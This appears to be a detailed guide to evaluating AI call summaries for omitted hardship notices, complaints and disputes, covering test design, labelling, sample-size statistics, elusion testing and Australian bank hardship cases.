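- Source: section 72 of the National Credit Code.
- The customer must convey that they cannot, or will not be able to, meet their payments.
- The customer need not use the word "hardship" or give a reason.
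- The lender must decide on the notice, normally within 21 days, so a colleague has to pass it to the hardship team.
- The summary must include the inability to pay, and the reason if the customer gave one.

The last line matters most because it specifies what the test should look for. If a customer disputes a US credit card charge, that line would also require the summary to show whether the agent told them to put the dispute in writing.

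### Matched calls

Each trigger then goes into a call that had none, such as one about a change of address. A matched version of the call has a neutral remark of similar length in the same place. For example, the borrower might say "I can't make the full payment this month or next" in one version and "I'm working from home this month and next" in the other.

Inserting a trigger is easier than removing one from a real call, where traces of it often remain elsewhere. Comparison with the matched call, which lacks the trigger, shows whether the system reports hardship when nobody mentioned any and which other facts the trigger displaced. For example, if the new address is missing only from the summary that includes the hardship notice, the model has dropped the address to make room for the notice.

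The agent's reply should work in both calls. "Okay" does, but "I'm sorry to hear that" would make no sense in the matched call and gives the model another clue. The added line mustn't stand out either, as the Harry Potter sentences did among the poems in AbsenceBench. One check is to ask people who haven't seen the call which line was added. If they guess right more often than chance, the line needs rewriting.

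### Changing one thing at a time

The company can then change one feature of the call and leave the rest alone.

| Feature | Standard version | Changed version |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "I can't make the full payment this month or next" | "Things are a bit tight until I'm back at work" |
| Position | Early in the call | Late in the call |
| Mentions | One | Two |
| Role | An aside | The reason for the call |
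| Agent's reaction | "Okay" | Asks a follow-up question |
| Transcript | Corrected by hand | Straight from speech recognition |
| Speech | An accent the software transcribes well | Another dialect, or a second-language speaker |

If recall falls when the hardship remark moves from early to late in the call, position is the likely cause, because nothing else changed. The effect of the remark's role is harder to separate from position, because the reason for a call usually comes first. One solution is to keep the remark where it is and change the opening request.

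Testing every combination of these seven features would take 128 versions of each call. Changing one feature at a time takes only eight, but can miss failures that occur only when two features are combined. For example, a model's summaries might include indirect remarks and late remarks, but omit an indirect remark made in the last ten seconds. A few such combinations that occur often in the company's own calls are worth adding.

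The standard version shouldn't be too easy. If the customer makes the same explicit statement three times, every model may keep it whatever else changes, and the test will have the same problem as HELM's perfect scores.

### Transcription errors and accents

Studies disagree about how much transcription errors harm summaries. *SAUCE* (Sung, Kandula and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to summarise phone conversations in Arabic, Spanish, Mandarin and Russian, first from good English translations and then from machine transcripts that another model had translated. The share of important facts in the summaries fell by nearly half, but faithfulness stayed above 90% because the summaries had become more generic. Most lenders don't translate their calls, so the loss would probably be smaller for them.

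By contrast, *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (2025) found that summaries of meetings were highly robust to transcription errors. The choice of score may explain part of the disagreement. In *Afrispeech-Dialog* (2025), a study of conversations that include medical consultations, BERTScore showed no significant difference between summaries of human and machine transcripts, but an LLM judge scored the summaries of machine transcripts 2 to 5 points lower on average. None of the three studies counted trigger statements, so a lender has to test for itself whether transcription errors cause summaries to omit them.

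A cheap way to produce realistic transcription errors is to have software read the invented call aloud and then transcribe the recording. *DialogPII* (2026) did this with invented dialogues in 11 languages. This produces an error-filled version of a clean transcript, although synthetic voices are probably easier to transcribe than a tired customer on a bad line.

Hiring people to act out the calls costs more but is more realistic. In *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues* (Beck, Beranek and colleagues, 2026), 156 speakers of 14 varieties of English improvised 873 calls on subjects that included banking and insurance. Averaged over 12 speech recognition models, the word error rate was 6.2% for Australian speakers and 14.8% for Singaporean speakers. Even the most accurate model had a rate of 4.7% for Australian speakers and 11.1% for Scottish speakers. The calls come without summaries, but their licence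 allows reuse, so a lender could build its own test with them.

Every speaker should say the trigger in the same words so that the test can isolate the effect of accent. Some second-language speakers should also give the same information in their own words, because their wording needs testing too.

The lender should count triggers in both the transcript and the summary. Suppose customers mention 100 triggers, of which 95 are recognisable in the transcripts and 76 in the summaries. The language model kept 80% of the triggers it received (76 out of 95), but trigger recall measured from the audio is 76%. The 80% figure is more useful for improving the prompt, while the 76% figure matters to customers.

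### Stated, softened or absent

Three labels are enough for most summaries:

- **Stated:** a trained colleague who read only the summary would take the required action.
- **Softened:** the summary touches on the subject, but too weakly for the colleague to act.
- **Absent:** the summary has nothing about it.

Only "stated" counts towards trigger recall. Keeping "softened" separate helps with repairs, because a model that softens a remark has at least detected its subject. If the summary reverses the remark, as in "customer can pay in full", the trigger counts as absent and the summary also has a commission error.

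Complaints and hardship specialists should decide what each call requires, because they know the rules. Ordinary staff should label the summaries, since specialists may spot a faint hint that an ordinary colleague would miss. The labellers should read each summary before they see the trigger, because someone who already knows that the borrower has depression can easily read it into "customer mentioned work situation". The people who wrote the summary prompt shouldn't label its results.

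At least two people should label each summary independently. The share of labels on which they agree can be misleading, so researchers often use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two labellers each mark 95 of 100 summaries as "stated" and 5 as "absent", but no summary is marked "absent" by both. They agree on 90% of the summaries but on none of the lost triggers. By chance alone they would agree on 90.5% (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05), so kappa is about −0.05.

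Annotators benefit from practice. In *Why Synthetic Isn't Real Yet* (Devanathan, Nathan and Kumar, 2025), two annotators had three rounds of training before labelling features of contact-centre calls. Their agreement with a language model given the same instructions was between 0.6 and 0.8 on every feature. A lender shouldn't expect agreement that high on indirect remarks. Sung and colleagues describe an older dataset in which people judged whether a conversation supported a given statement, and all the annotators agreed on only half of the statements.

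Once people have labelled a few hundred summaries, a model could label the rest, but it needs testing too. The small matching model in *SAUCE* correctly rejected only 64% of unsupported statements when it had the relevant passage, and 40% when it searched the whole conversation. In many of its mistakes, it confused who had said or done something. That model is weak by today's standards, so a current one would probably do better. The lender could check this as Patel, Agrawal and Kumar (2024) tested scores for contact-centre summaries in *Tweak to Trust*, by deliberately altering the summaries. Someone would soften or delete a trigger in a good summary and see whether the label changes.

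### Borderline complaints

Some disagreements are about how to interpret the call rather than the summary. As the *Davis* case showed, even judges and banks can spend years deciding whether a customer has complained. The lender should settle such questions before generating any summaries, so that nobody can adjust the answers to suit the results.

Three specialists could each compare the remark with the definition in the inventory. If they all agree, the remark is added to the test as a trigger or a non-trigger. If they don't, a named person decides, marks the remark as borderline, and writes down the reason so that later cases can follow it. For a borderline remark, the best summary usually reports what the customer said without calling it a complaint.

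The test should include borderline cases because they are the remarks a model is most likely to leave out. Suppose the summaries keep 95 of 100 clear triggers and 8 of 20 borderline ones. Recall is 95% without the borderline cases and 86% with them (103 out of 120). The lender should report both recall figures.

### Near-misses

A test made up only of triggers and neutral calls rewards a system that reports problems too readily, because it contains no near-misses, which are remarks that sound like triggers but don't require any action.

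| Remark | What it resembles | Why it needs no action |
|---|---|---|
| "This weather is driving me mad" | Complaint | The lender isn't responsible for the weather |
| "My last bank took weeks to ring anyone back" | Complaint | It is about another firm |
| "I had depression at university, but I've been fine for years" | Vulnerability disclosure | It has no bearing on the customer's present needs |
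| "I could never pay my rent on time as a student" | Hardship notice | It is about the past |
| "I didn't recognise that payment at first, but it was my gym" | Dispute | The customer has solved the mystery |

A summary may mention these remarks. It fails only if it would lead the reader to do something unnecessary, which depends on the reader. "Customer complained about the weather" won't mislead a colleague, but software that searches summaries for "complained" might log it as a complaint.

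The false alarm rate for near-misses should have its own line in the results. If a system wrongly reports a problem in 2% of 900 ordinary calls and 30% of 100 near-miss calls, the combined rate is 4.8%, which hides how often the system mistakes a grumble for a problem.

### Four ways to say the same thing

In the table, the hardship remark from the invented call becomes less direct with each row. A summary that contains only "Payment date moved to the 24th" would get the label "absent" in every row.

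| Customer's words | Expected status | Summary labelled "stated" | Summary labelled "softened" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I am in hardship" | Hardship notice | "Customer says they are in hardship" | "Customer discussed their finances" |
| "I can't make the full payment this month or next" | Hardship notice | "Cannot pay in full this month or next" | "Customer asked about upcoming payments" |
| "There won't be enough in my account for the whole payment until I'm back at work" | Hardship notice | "Will not have enough for the full payment until back at work" | "Customer is currently off work" |
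| "Things are a bit tight until I'm back at work" | Possible hardship, needs a follow-up question | "Says money is tight until back at work, agent did not ask about payments" | "Customer mentioned returning to work" |

The labels depend on what a colleague would do after reading the summary. If the borrower says "I can't make the full payment this month or next" and the summary says "customer in hardship", the trigger counts as stated, because a colleague would still refer the case. The summary omits how long the problem will last, but the hardship team can ask.

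A summary can understate or overstate the hint in the last row. "Customer mentioned returning to work" is too weak, and "customer cannot make their payments" is a commission error, because the borrower hasn't said that. An Australian lender might decide to treat the hint as a full notice, given how broadly ASIC interpreted Sumit's calls. The inventory should then record that decision, and the expected status changes for every system in the test.

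"Things are a bit hectic until I'm back at work" is a good near-miss for the same row. A model that reports money trouble for both sentences is probably reacting to the sentence pattern rather than to "tight".

### Choosing the next step

Labelling still relies on somebody's opinion of what a colleague would do. A more direct test is to give people the summary and see what they do. In *Decision-Oriented Text Evaluation*, Huang, Wang and Chen (2025) judged daily stock market reports by the trades that people and language models made after reading only those reports.

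For a lender, the reader would see only the summary and choose one or more of these steps:

- do nothing
- refer the customer to the hardship team
- log a complaint
- open an inquiry into a payment
- ask what support the customer needs
- open the transcript, because the summary doesn't contain enough to decide

For the invented call, the right answer is all four of the middle steps, and only summary C gives readers enough to choose them.

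Readers who have the option to open the transcript don't have to guess. A lender should count that choice separately from successes and failures. Choosing the transcript protects the customer, but if readers do so for half the calls, the summaries aren't saving much time.

A list of options also reminds readers what to look for. Someone who hadn't thought of hardship may do so on seeing "refer the customer to the hardship team". The test should therefore begin with an open question, such as "What, if anything, needs doing?", and show the list only after the reader has answered. It should also include many routine calls, so that readers don't expect a trigger every time.

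Other readers should do the same task with the full transcript. Suppose that, in 100 calls with a hardship notice, readers of the transcript refer the customer in 90 and readers of the summary do so in 60. The summary accounts for the 30 additional missed referrals. Readers of the transcript missed the other 10 despite having all the information, so better summaries wouldn't prevent those failures, but better training might.

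Using a language model as the reader would be much cheaper. In *MaxIM*, Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026) judge running summaries partly by how well a second model does its task with them. But a model may not behave like the staff. After reading journalists' morning reports, the models in Huang and colleagues' study made about 13 decisions to buy on average, compared with fewer than 3 for the people. A model that acts this readily might respond to a faint hint that a busy colleague would ignore, making the summaries look safer than they are. People also vary so much that a lender needs more than two or three readers. With one set of closing reports, one investor was right 75% of the time and the other two about 49%. If the summary goes to software next, the lender should use that software as the reader in the test.

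### Where the test can mislead

Invented calls are usually too tidy. Devanathan and colleagues compared real contact-centre calls with ones written by language models. The invented calls used formal language in 40% to 50% of turns, against 15% to 20% in real calls, and positive turns were about three to four times as common as in real calls. Nearly 90% of the invented calls were highly coherent, compared with 50% to 60% of the real ones. Larger models wrote more realistic sentences but didn't reproduce the hesitations and transcription errors of real calls.

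A trigger is probably easier to notice in a tidy call than in a messy one. If so, failing the test is strong evidence of a problem, but passing it is weaker evidence of safety. The lender can check this by having specialists find triggers in a sample of real calls, then comparing recall on those calls with recall on the invented ones.

Tuning a prompt on tidy calls is also risky. In the same study, models answered questions about real calls, such as whether the agent had verified the customer's name. Their average F1 score was 0.664 with prompts tuned on real transcripts and 0.598 with those tuned on the best set of invented transcripts.

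Another weakness of public data is that models may have seen it in training. TweetSumm and its summaries have been public since 2021. Beck and colleagues kept their calls private until release for this reason, but models trained since then may have seen them. They recommend using private tests or regularly adding new material, and a lender that writes its own calls can do both.

Vendors can also tune their products to a test they know. This is a problem if they tune to particular sentences, but not if they tune to the inventory, because the lender wants a product that looks for hardship notices. If recall is 98% on last year's wordings and 80% on new ones with the same meaning, the product has probably learned the old sentences. The test calls are hard to keep secret when the vendor's own servers process them, so the lender should mix them with other calls, use test accounts to keep them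 out of real customers' files, and write new wordings for each round.

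## How many calls must be checked to trust a low miss rate?

A lender can test its summaries on invented hardship notices, but to measure the miss rate on real calls it has to find real notices, and most calls have none. If 4% of calls contain a hardship notice and the summaries omit 5% of those notices, only 1 call in 500 has a summary that misses one. A supervisor who checks 100 random calls then has an 82% chance of finding no omitted notices.

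It makes more sense to judge the summaries on the calls that contain a trigger. A call passes only if its summary states every trigger. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of these calls fail, a lender has to check 299 of them and find no failures.

### The zero-failure rule

If the true miss rate is *p*, each call passes with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* calls all pass with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a miss rate of 1%, a clean run of 100 calls happens 37% of the time, so it is weak evidence that the rate is below 1%. A clean run of 299 calls happens just under 5% of the time.

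Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench*, use this calculation to plan small trials in which no patient may suffer the side effect in question. They set the chance of a clean run equal to *α*, the risk of error the researcher will accept:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = *α*, so *n* = ln *α* ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

For *α* = 0.05 and *p* = 0.01, that gives 298.07, which rounds up to 299. The "rule of three" approximates the upper limit on the miss rate as 3 ÷ *n* when *n* checked calls contain no misses.

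The table shows how many random calls a lender would have to read, on average, to come across enough triggers.

| To show a miss rate below | Calls with a trigger, all passing | Random calls if 4% have a trigger | Random calls if 0.5% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 1,475 | 11,800 |
| 2% | 149 | 3,725 | 29,800 |
| 1% | 299 | 7,475 | 59,800 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 14,950 | 119,600 |

At five minutes per transcript, checking 7,475 calls takes about 620 hours, and checking 59,800 takes almost 5,000. Lawyers who search large document collections have the same problem. According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), estimating recall to within five percentage points takes about 385 relevant documents, which means reading 38,500 random ones if 1% are relevant.

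Drawing the 299 calls from the complaints log, or from calls a detector has flagged, would probably understate the miss rate, because summaries are more likely to keep triggers that a person or detector has already recognised.

The rule can also reject good systems. A system with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has a 78% chance of at least one failure in 299 calls. A failure therefore doesn't prove that the rate is above 1%, a point that *Coordinated surveillance system under the One Health approach for cross‐border pathogens* makes about testing animals for disease. A lender that wants to allow for one failure can check 473 calls instead, but it has to decide that before it starts.

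Repeating the test until the system passes doesn't work either. A system with a miss rate of exactly 1% passes the 299-call test about 5% of the time, so ten attempts with fresh calls give it a 40% chance of passing at least once. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) describes a similar mistake in legal work, where teams often recalculate recall after each batch and stop the first time it reaches the target. In the paper's simplest example, a team aiming for 50% recall with a sample of 10 relevant documents achieves about 45% on average.

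### Sampling what nobody flagged

Legal teams use a method that takes less work, the elusion test. In a US lawsuit, each side may have to hand over the relevant documents from a collection of millions, and software picks out the likely ones for lawyers to read. An elusion test counts the relevant documents in a random sample of those the software left behind. *There is no one size fits all sample size*, from ACEDS, an association of specialists in this work, explains that the test has become popular partly because plain random sampling is so burdensome when relevant documents are rare.

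With call summaries, a call is unflagged if its summary mentions no trigger. Suppose a lender has 100,000 calls. The summaries of 5,000 mention a trigger, and staff confirm 3,800 of these against the transcripts. The lender picks 1,500 of the other 95,000 calls at random, reads their transcripts in full and finds no trigger in any.

1. The upper limit on the share of unflagged calls with a trigger is 1 − 0.05^(1 ÷ 1,500), or 0.2%.
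2. 0.2% of 95,000 is 190 missed calls.
3. Recall is therefore at least 3,800 ÷ (3,800 + 190), or about 95%.

If one of the 1,500 calls contains a trigger, the upper limit rises to about 0.32%, or 300 missed calls, and recall could be as low as 93%.

The lower limit is much more informative than the best single estimate, which is 100% after any clean sample, however small. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, warns that this gives people who evaluate their own work a reason to read less. If the lender had read only 100 unflagged calls and found no misses, it could still have reported an estimate of 100%, but the lower limit would have been 58%.

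The elusion rate is not useful on its own. Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, imagine a review that finds nothing in a collection where 1% of documents are relevant. Its elusion rate is 1%, which sounds excellent. A complaints field that always reads "none found" looks accurate for the same reason.

The same paper gives a limit of 0.23% after a sample of 1,600 with no misses, whereas the formula above gives 0.19%. The paper's figure is higher because it uses a two-sided interval, which leaves a 2.5% risk of error at each end instead of 5% at one. Either method is acceptable if the lender chooses it in advance.

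The same sample gives a weaker guarantee for a rare trigger. If only 500 of the 3,800 confirmed calls contained a hardship notice, the unflagged calls could still contain 190 missed ones, and recall for hardship notices could be as low as 72%.

### The calls outside the sample

An elusion test assumes that people handled the flagged items correctly. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, a 2026 ACEDS article, gives an invented example of 5 million documents, where the elusion sample alone gives a recall of 76%. Adding samples of the documents that reviewers had accepted and rejected lowers that figure to 37%, mostly because the reviewers had wrongly rejected so many. The article's writer advises plaintiffs, who benefit from stricter checks, but the article also cites real cases. In a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave, an elusion sample gave a recall of 100%, whereas an expert's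 blind check of a random sample from the whole collection gave 64%.

Courts have started to require the fuller check. The United States District Court, N.D. Illinois, in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litig* (2018), ordered samples of 500 documents that reviewers had accepted, 500 that they had rejected and 2,000 that the software had excluded. An expert had to read all 3,000 without knowing which group each came from. eDiscovery Today's *Informal Discovery Dispute as to TAR Implementation Resolved by Court* (2025) reports that a New Jersey judge imposed the same method on a company that had proposed a narrower one.

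The lender's equivalents are the 3,800 confirmed calls and the 1,200 that staff rejected. If 5% of the rejected calls actually contained a trigger, staff would have missed 60 more, and the lower limit on recall for the whole process would fall from 95% to 94%. These would be staff errors, since the summaries had mentioned the trigger, but the customers would be no better off than if the summaries had omitted it.

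Confirmed calls can also have faulty summaries. A summary that mentions the borrower's complaint but omits their inability to pay still counts as a success in the elusion test, because it mentions at least one trigger. If 5% of the 3,800 summaries omit a second trigger, another 190 are faulty, as many as the whole allowance for the unflagged calls. To find these omissions, the lender has to read a sample of confirmed calls in full and check each type of trigger separately.

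Under the Illinois order, recall of 70% to 80% is also consistent with an adequate review but doesn't prove one, and the importance of the missed documents counts too. Those percentages would be far too low for a lender, because a document missed in that review may only repeat what others contain, while each hardship notice comes from a different borrower.

### A good average and a bad group

A lender can also divide the calls into groups, called strata, and take a random sample from each. The obvious divisions are channel, product and type of customer, because phone calls, unlike chats, go through speech recognition, each product may have its own summary template, and speech recognition makes more mistakes with some accents than others.

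Webber's formula for combining the groups is:

Estimated missed calls = Σ *N* × *r* ÷ *n*

*N* is the number of unflagged calls in a group, *n* is the number of those the lender reads, and *r* is the number of calls read that have a trigger. In this example, the lender reads 500 unflagged calls for each of three products, and the results are worse than before.

| Product | Unflagged calls | Triggers in 500 read | Estimated missed | Confirmed | Estimated recall |
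|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit cards | 60,000 | 0 | 0 | 2,000 | 100% |
| Mortgages | 25,000 | 1 | 50 | 1,500 | 97% |
| Car loans | 10,000 | 5 | 100 | 300 | 75% |
| All | 95,000 | 6 | 150 | 3,800 | 96% |

The summaries lose about a quarter of the triggers in calls about car loans, even though overall recall is 96%, a figure that would satisfy most managers. Because the car loan estimate rests on only five finds, the true recall could be from about 56% to 90%, but even 90% is well below the overall figure.

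The credit card figure needs caution for the opposite reason. Even with no finds in 500 calls, the AI could still have missed about 360 of the 60,000, which would put recall at 85%. The lender should read more credit card calls. It also has to weight the groups by size, as the formula does. Dividing all 6 finds by 1,500 and multiplying by 95,000 would give 380 missed calls instead of 150, because the sample deliberately includes a disproportionate number of car loan calls.

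The zero-failure rule also applies to each group separately. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, recommends the rule of three for age and gender subgroups. If second-language speakers make a tenth of the calls with a trigger, a random sample of 299 of those calls contains about 30 of theirs. If all 30 pass, that only shows that the miss rate for these customers is below about 10%. Showing that it is below 1% takes 299 of their calls. A small lender may not have that many in a year, but it can then check them all and report exactly how many failed.

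### When the checkers make mistakes

All of this assumes that whoever reads a transcript recognises every trigger in it. Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* describes the Redgrave study, in which a 24-person team found 64% of the relevant documents and an AI tool found 88%. According to Grossman and Cormack, equally qualified reviewers disagree on about 30% of documents. Triggers are more clearly defined than "relevant to the lawsuit", so trained readers may do better, but they won't be perfect.

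A clean sample is less reassuring if readers miss some triggers. If they recognise only 70% of triggers, the upper limit rises from 0.2% to about 0.29% (0.2% ÷ 0.7). The lender's 190 possible missed calls become about 270, and the lower limit on recall falls from 95% to 93%. Vets allow for this when they test a herd, and *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* lists formulas for tests that fail to detect some infected animals.

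Checkers can also see faults that aren't there. When they make both kinds of mistake, the standard correction is one that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to AI judges, and it works the same way for people:

True rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here sensitivity is the checkers' detection rate, and specificity is 100% minus their false alarm rate. Suppose checkers with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97% review 1,000 summaries of calls with a trigger and mark 60 as faulty. The corrected miss rate is (0.06 + 0.97 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.97 − 1), or 3.4%. About 34 summaries were actually faulty. The checkers caught about 31 of those and wrongly marked about 29 sound ones.

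The reported rate was too high because sound summaries greatly outnumber faulty ones, so wrongly flagging even 3% of the sound ones produces many false reports. Lee and colleagues show that above a certain true rate, the reported rate becomes too low instead. For these checkers, that point is 23%.

To measure sensitivity and specificity, the lender needs some summaries with reliable answers, perhaps agreed by a panel of specialists. These measurements are uncertain too. With 100 faulty and 300 sound summaries, the 95% interval for the miss rate that Lee and colleagues recommend runs from about 0.4% to 6.1%. The lender couldn't claim a miss rate below 1%, or even below 5%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity, so adding more sound summaries would narrow the interval most.

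When the rate is very low, the formula can give a negative result. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used it on a model's judgements about whether reviewers of scientific papers had made similar points. The model had recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. If a judge with those error rates reported that 3% of summaries were faulty, the corrected rate would be slightly below zero, because false alarms alone would account for the 3%. At that level, it is better to have a second person confirm every reported fault. This removes most false alarms but doesn't find the faults that the first checker missed.

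*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) points out that a perfect calibration score doesn't prove that a checker is perfect. By the zero-failure rule, a checker who catches all 20 known faults could still be missing up to 14% of faults.

### What a missed notice is worth

A detector that reads transcripts usually gives each call a score, and the lender has to decide how high the score must be before a person reviews the call. If the score is a reliable probability, the answer comes from comparing expected costs. Reviewing a call is worthwhile when:

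Probability of a lost notice × cost of missing it > cost of the review

If a review costs $5 and a missed hardship notice costs $1,000, the lender should review any call with more than a 0.5% chance of containing a missed notice. Reviews at that cut-off are worth doing even though 199 of 200 may find nothing. If reviewers recognise only 90% of missed notices, the cut-off rises to 0.56%.

Raw scores often aren't reliable probabilities, so the lender can instead test several cut-offs on calls with known answers. In this invented example, the summaries omitted 50 hardship notices across 10,000 calls.

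| Cut-off | Notices recovered | Calls to review | Cost of reviews | Cost of notices still missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 30 | 100 | $500 | $20,000 | $20,500 |
| Medium | 42 | 600 | $3,000 | $8,000 | $11,000 |
| Low | 47 | 2,000 | $10,000 | $3,000 | $13,000 |

The high cut-off is the most expensive overall, even though it has the highest share of correct flags, at 30% compared with 7% for the medium one. Lowering the cut-off from medium to low recovers five more notices for an extra $7,000, or $1,400 each, which is worthwhile if a missed notice costs $5,000 but not if it costs $1,000.

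The $1,000 is the hardest number to justify. It should include the harm to the borrower as well as the lender's possible penalty, so choosing it involves the same moral choice as setting severity weights. A lender that can't agree on a figure can still ask whether it would spend $1,400 to find one more borrower who can't pay.

The table doesn't show that a very low cut-off makes reviewers less attentive, because they see almost nothing but false alarms. Grossman and Cormack describe an airline lawsuit in which one side handed over 97% of its relevant documents, but only about 600,000 of the 3.5 million documents it produced were relevant. The lender can add a few known hardship notices to the queue to see whether its reviewers still catch them.

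### When to measure again

The calculations assume that the sample is random, that the calls are independent and that nothing important changes. Real calls can violate all three assumptions. A sample of summaries leaves out calls too short to be summarised. Sumit, the Australian borrower whose lender missed his notices for months, rang repeatedly about the same problem, and a lender learns less from six calls by one person than from six calls by different people. The lender can reduce this problem by sampling customers first and then one call from each.

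A lender should measure the miss rate again after changing the language model, the prompt, the summary template or the speech recognition, and after launching a product or starting to serve a new group of customers. A rise in interest rates could also matter if more borrowers start describing money trouble in ways that the old sample didn't contain. ACEDS lists changed instructions, unfamiliar material and staff turnover among the reasons human reviewers' decisions become unreliable, so the checkers need retesting too.

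The correction for label errors may not work after a change of model. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had the same AI judge mark two models' answers to biology questions. On a scale where 0 is useless and 1 is perfect, the judge scored 0.18 on one model's answers and 0.53 on the other's. In one comparison, using a single set of error rates for both models gave high confidence that the less accurate model was the better one. Similarly, checkers who were good at spotting complaints the old model dropped may overlook complaints that a new model softens instead.

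Repeating the measurement needn't take another 620 hours. Most of that time went into finding 299 calls with a trigger, and a lender that may lawfully keep those transcripts can run the new system on them and check only the new summaries. It shouldn't also use them to tune the prompt. The lender also can't use the old calls to test how the system handles products introduced later.

Even without a known change, the lender can check about 25 new calls with a trigger each month, or 300 a year. Finding no misses in a year supports a miss rate below 1% only if the rate stayed steady. If the summaries began omitting one trigger in ten in December, there would be a 7% chance of finding no misses in that month's 25 calls. That chance would be 60% if they began omitting one in fifty.

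## What goes wrong when other work depends on the summary?

Omitting a hardship notice from a summary does most of its harm later, when someone who wasn't on the call makes a decision without knowing about the notice. Summary A of the invented call covers only the new payment date. The table shows how other people and software might use that summary. Lenders organise this work differently, so the entries are illustrations.

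| User | What they decide | Likely result with summary A | Do they check the recording? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next agent | How to help when the borrower rings again | Treats the earlier call as finished business | Rarely, with a customer waiting |
| Complaints team | Whether the lender was at fault | Never receives the case | Only if somebody refers the case |
| Hardship team | Whether to change the repayments | Never receives the case | Only if somebody refers the case |
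| Quality checker | Whether the agent handled the call well | Passes the agent | Sometimes |
| Trend analyst | Which problems are growing | Counts one date change | Rarely, because there are too many calls |
| Staff who prepare regulatory returns | How many complaints to report | Count none | No, they work from the complaints log |
| Ombudsman | Whose account to accept in a later dispute | Finds no mention of a missed callback | Yes, if it still exists |
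| Automated agent | Which message or fee comes next | Chases the borrower for the full payment | Only if its designers gave it access |

The complaints and hardship teams are best able to correct a poor summary, because they would normally speak to the borrower or read the transcript. But nobody who reads only summary A would have a reason to send them the case.

For quality checks, Amazon's manual recommends that managers review summaries instead of transcripts. A manager who did so here would see that the agent moved the date correctly, but not that the agent didn't respond to four trigger statements. The manager would therefore miss both the agent's failure and the model's, and the agent would get no feedback.

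An automated agent might do the most damage, because it can act on thousands of accounts before anyone looks at one. Before it charges a fee or starts collecting a debt, it should at least use the results of a separate search of the transcript.

Omissions are also harder to correct once the recording and transcript have been deleted. NatWest stores the transcript with the summary, so a later reader can compare them. UK data protection law sets no fixed period for keeping recordings, but a company mustn't keep personal data for longer than it needs. Suppose a lender deletes recordings and transcripts after one year and keeps summaries for six. For five years, summary A would be the only account of the call. When evidence is incomplete, an ombudsman decides what probably happened, and a file with no trace of a complaint would make the borrower's version harder to support. If the lender discovered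 the fault in the third year, it couldn't search the deleted calls for hardship notices that the summaries had omitted.

### The reject function at National Australia Bank

Two Australian court cases show what happens when hardship notices vanish between one part of a bank and another. Neither involved AI.

In August 2025, National Australia Bank (NAB) and its subsidiary AFSH Nominees received penalties of A$13 million and A$2.5 million for failing to answer 345 hardship notices in time. The Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v National Australia Bank* (2025) traces nearly all of the failures to the "reject hardship request" function in PowerCurve, the system NAB's hardship team used. The function had a few intended uses, but when staff used it in other circumstances, it removed the customer's account from the hardship workflow, so the team never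 sent a reply.

One of these customers, who had a credit card, lost their job in March 2020 when their employer cut a whole department. ASIC's *Concise Statement* (2024), which set out the regulator's claim, quotes the customer's explanation that they were still on probation and got only a week's notice. NAB's reply was due by 9 April 2020, but the customer did not receive it until 11 February 2025.

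NAB found the problem in 2023 while answering questions from ASIC, which was examining how lenders handled hardship. The bank later reviewed about 12,600 rejected notices and found that staff had used the function incorrectly 746 times since 2016, about 6% of cases. At that rate, a random check of 50 rejected notices would have had a 95% chance of finding at least one error, but the system treated these cases as finished, so someone would have had to think of checking them.

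The reasons listed in ASIC's claim also show how much a short label can leave out. Some entries have a full paragraph in the customer's own words, while others have only "Other" or "Expenses". An AI summary with a hardship field could have the same problem. In the invented call, "Hardship: yes, reason: other" would get the borrower to the right team but leave out the depression that supports their request.

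### The lost forms at Westpac

ASIC sued Westpac, another large Australian bank, in September 2023. Sophie Grace's *Westpac's alleged breach and the severe consequences if proven* (2023), a law firm's account of the claim, counts 229 notices without a written response. The number had grown to 277 by the judgment in May 2026. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Westpac Banking Corporation* (2026), at least 1,013 online applications had either never reached the hardship team or not been processed properly.

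Customers filled in a form on the bank's website. A system called OneClick was supposed to pass the form to other systems, which delivered it to the hardship team. It could get lost in several places:

- Network faults and a batching error stopped some forms from leaving OneClick's database for a shared drive.
- A wrongly configured file transfer stopped others from leaving the shared drive.
- The website accepted forms without a valid account number, but the software then transferred them no further.
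- Formatting problems kept some forms from loading in the collections systems.

Westpac did have a check, a reconciliation report that listed missing applications, but staff didn't raise them with the right teams. Between September 2017 and January 2022, the bank also received 16 complaints about unanswered notices, and its staff filed IT tickets and incident reports. It didn't identify the first of the system failures until 31 January 2022, after a customer rang to ask about their application.

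Westpac argued that a bank of its size couldn't realistically have spotted a wider problem from 16 complaints. The judge was unimpressed and found that some of the bank's submissions had a "tin-eared quality". But even if each complaint concerned a different one of the 277 notices, about 94% of the notices produced no recorded complaint, so a lender can't rely on customers to tell it that their notices have disappeared.

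AI summaries could weaken even that signal. Suppose a customer rings to say they applied for help two months ago and have heard nothing. "Customer asked about the status of an application" would be accurate, but it would record a warning about a broken system as a routine enquiry.

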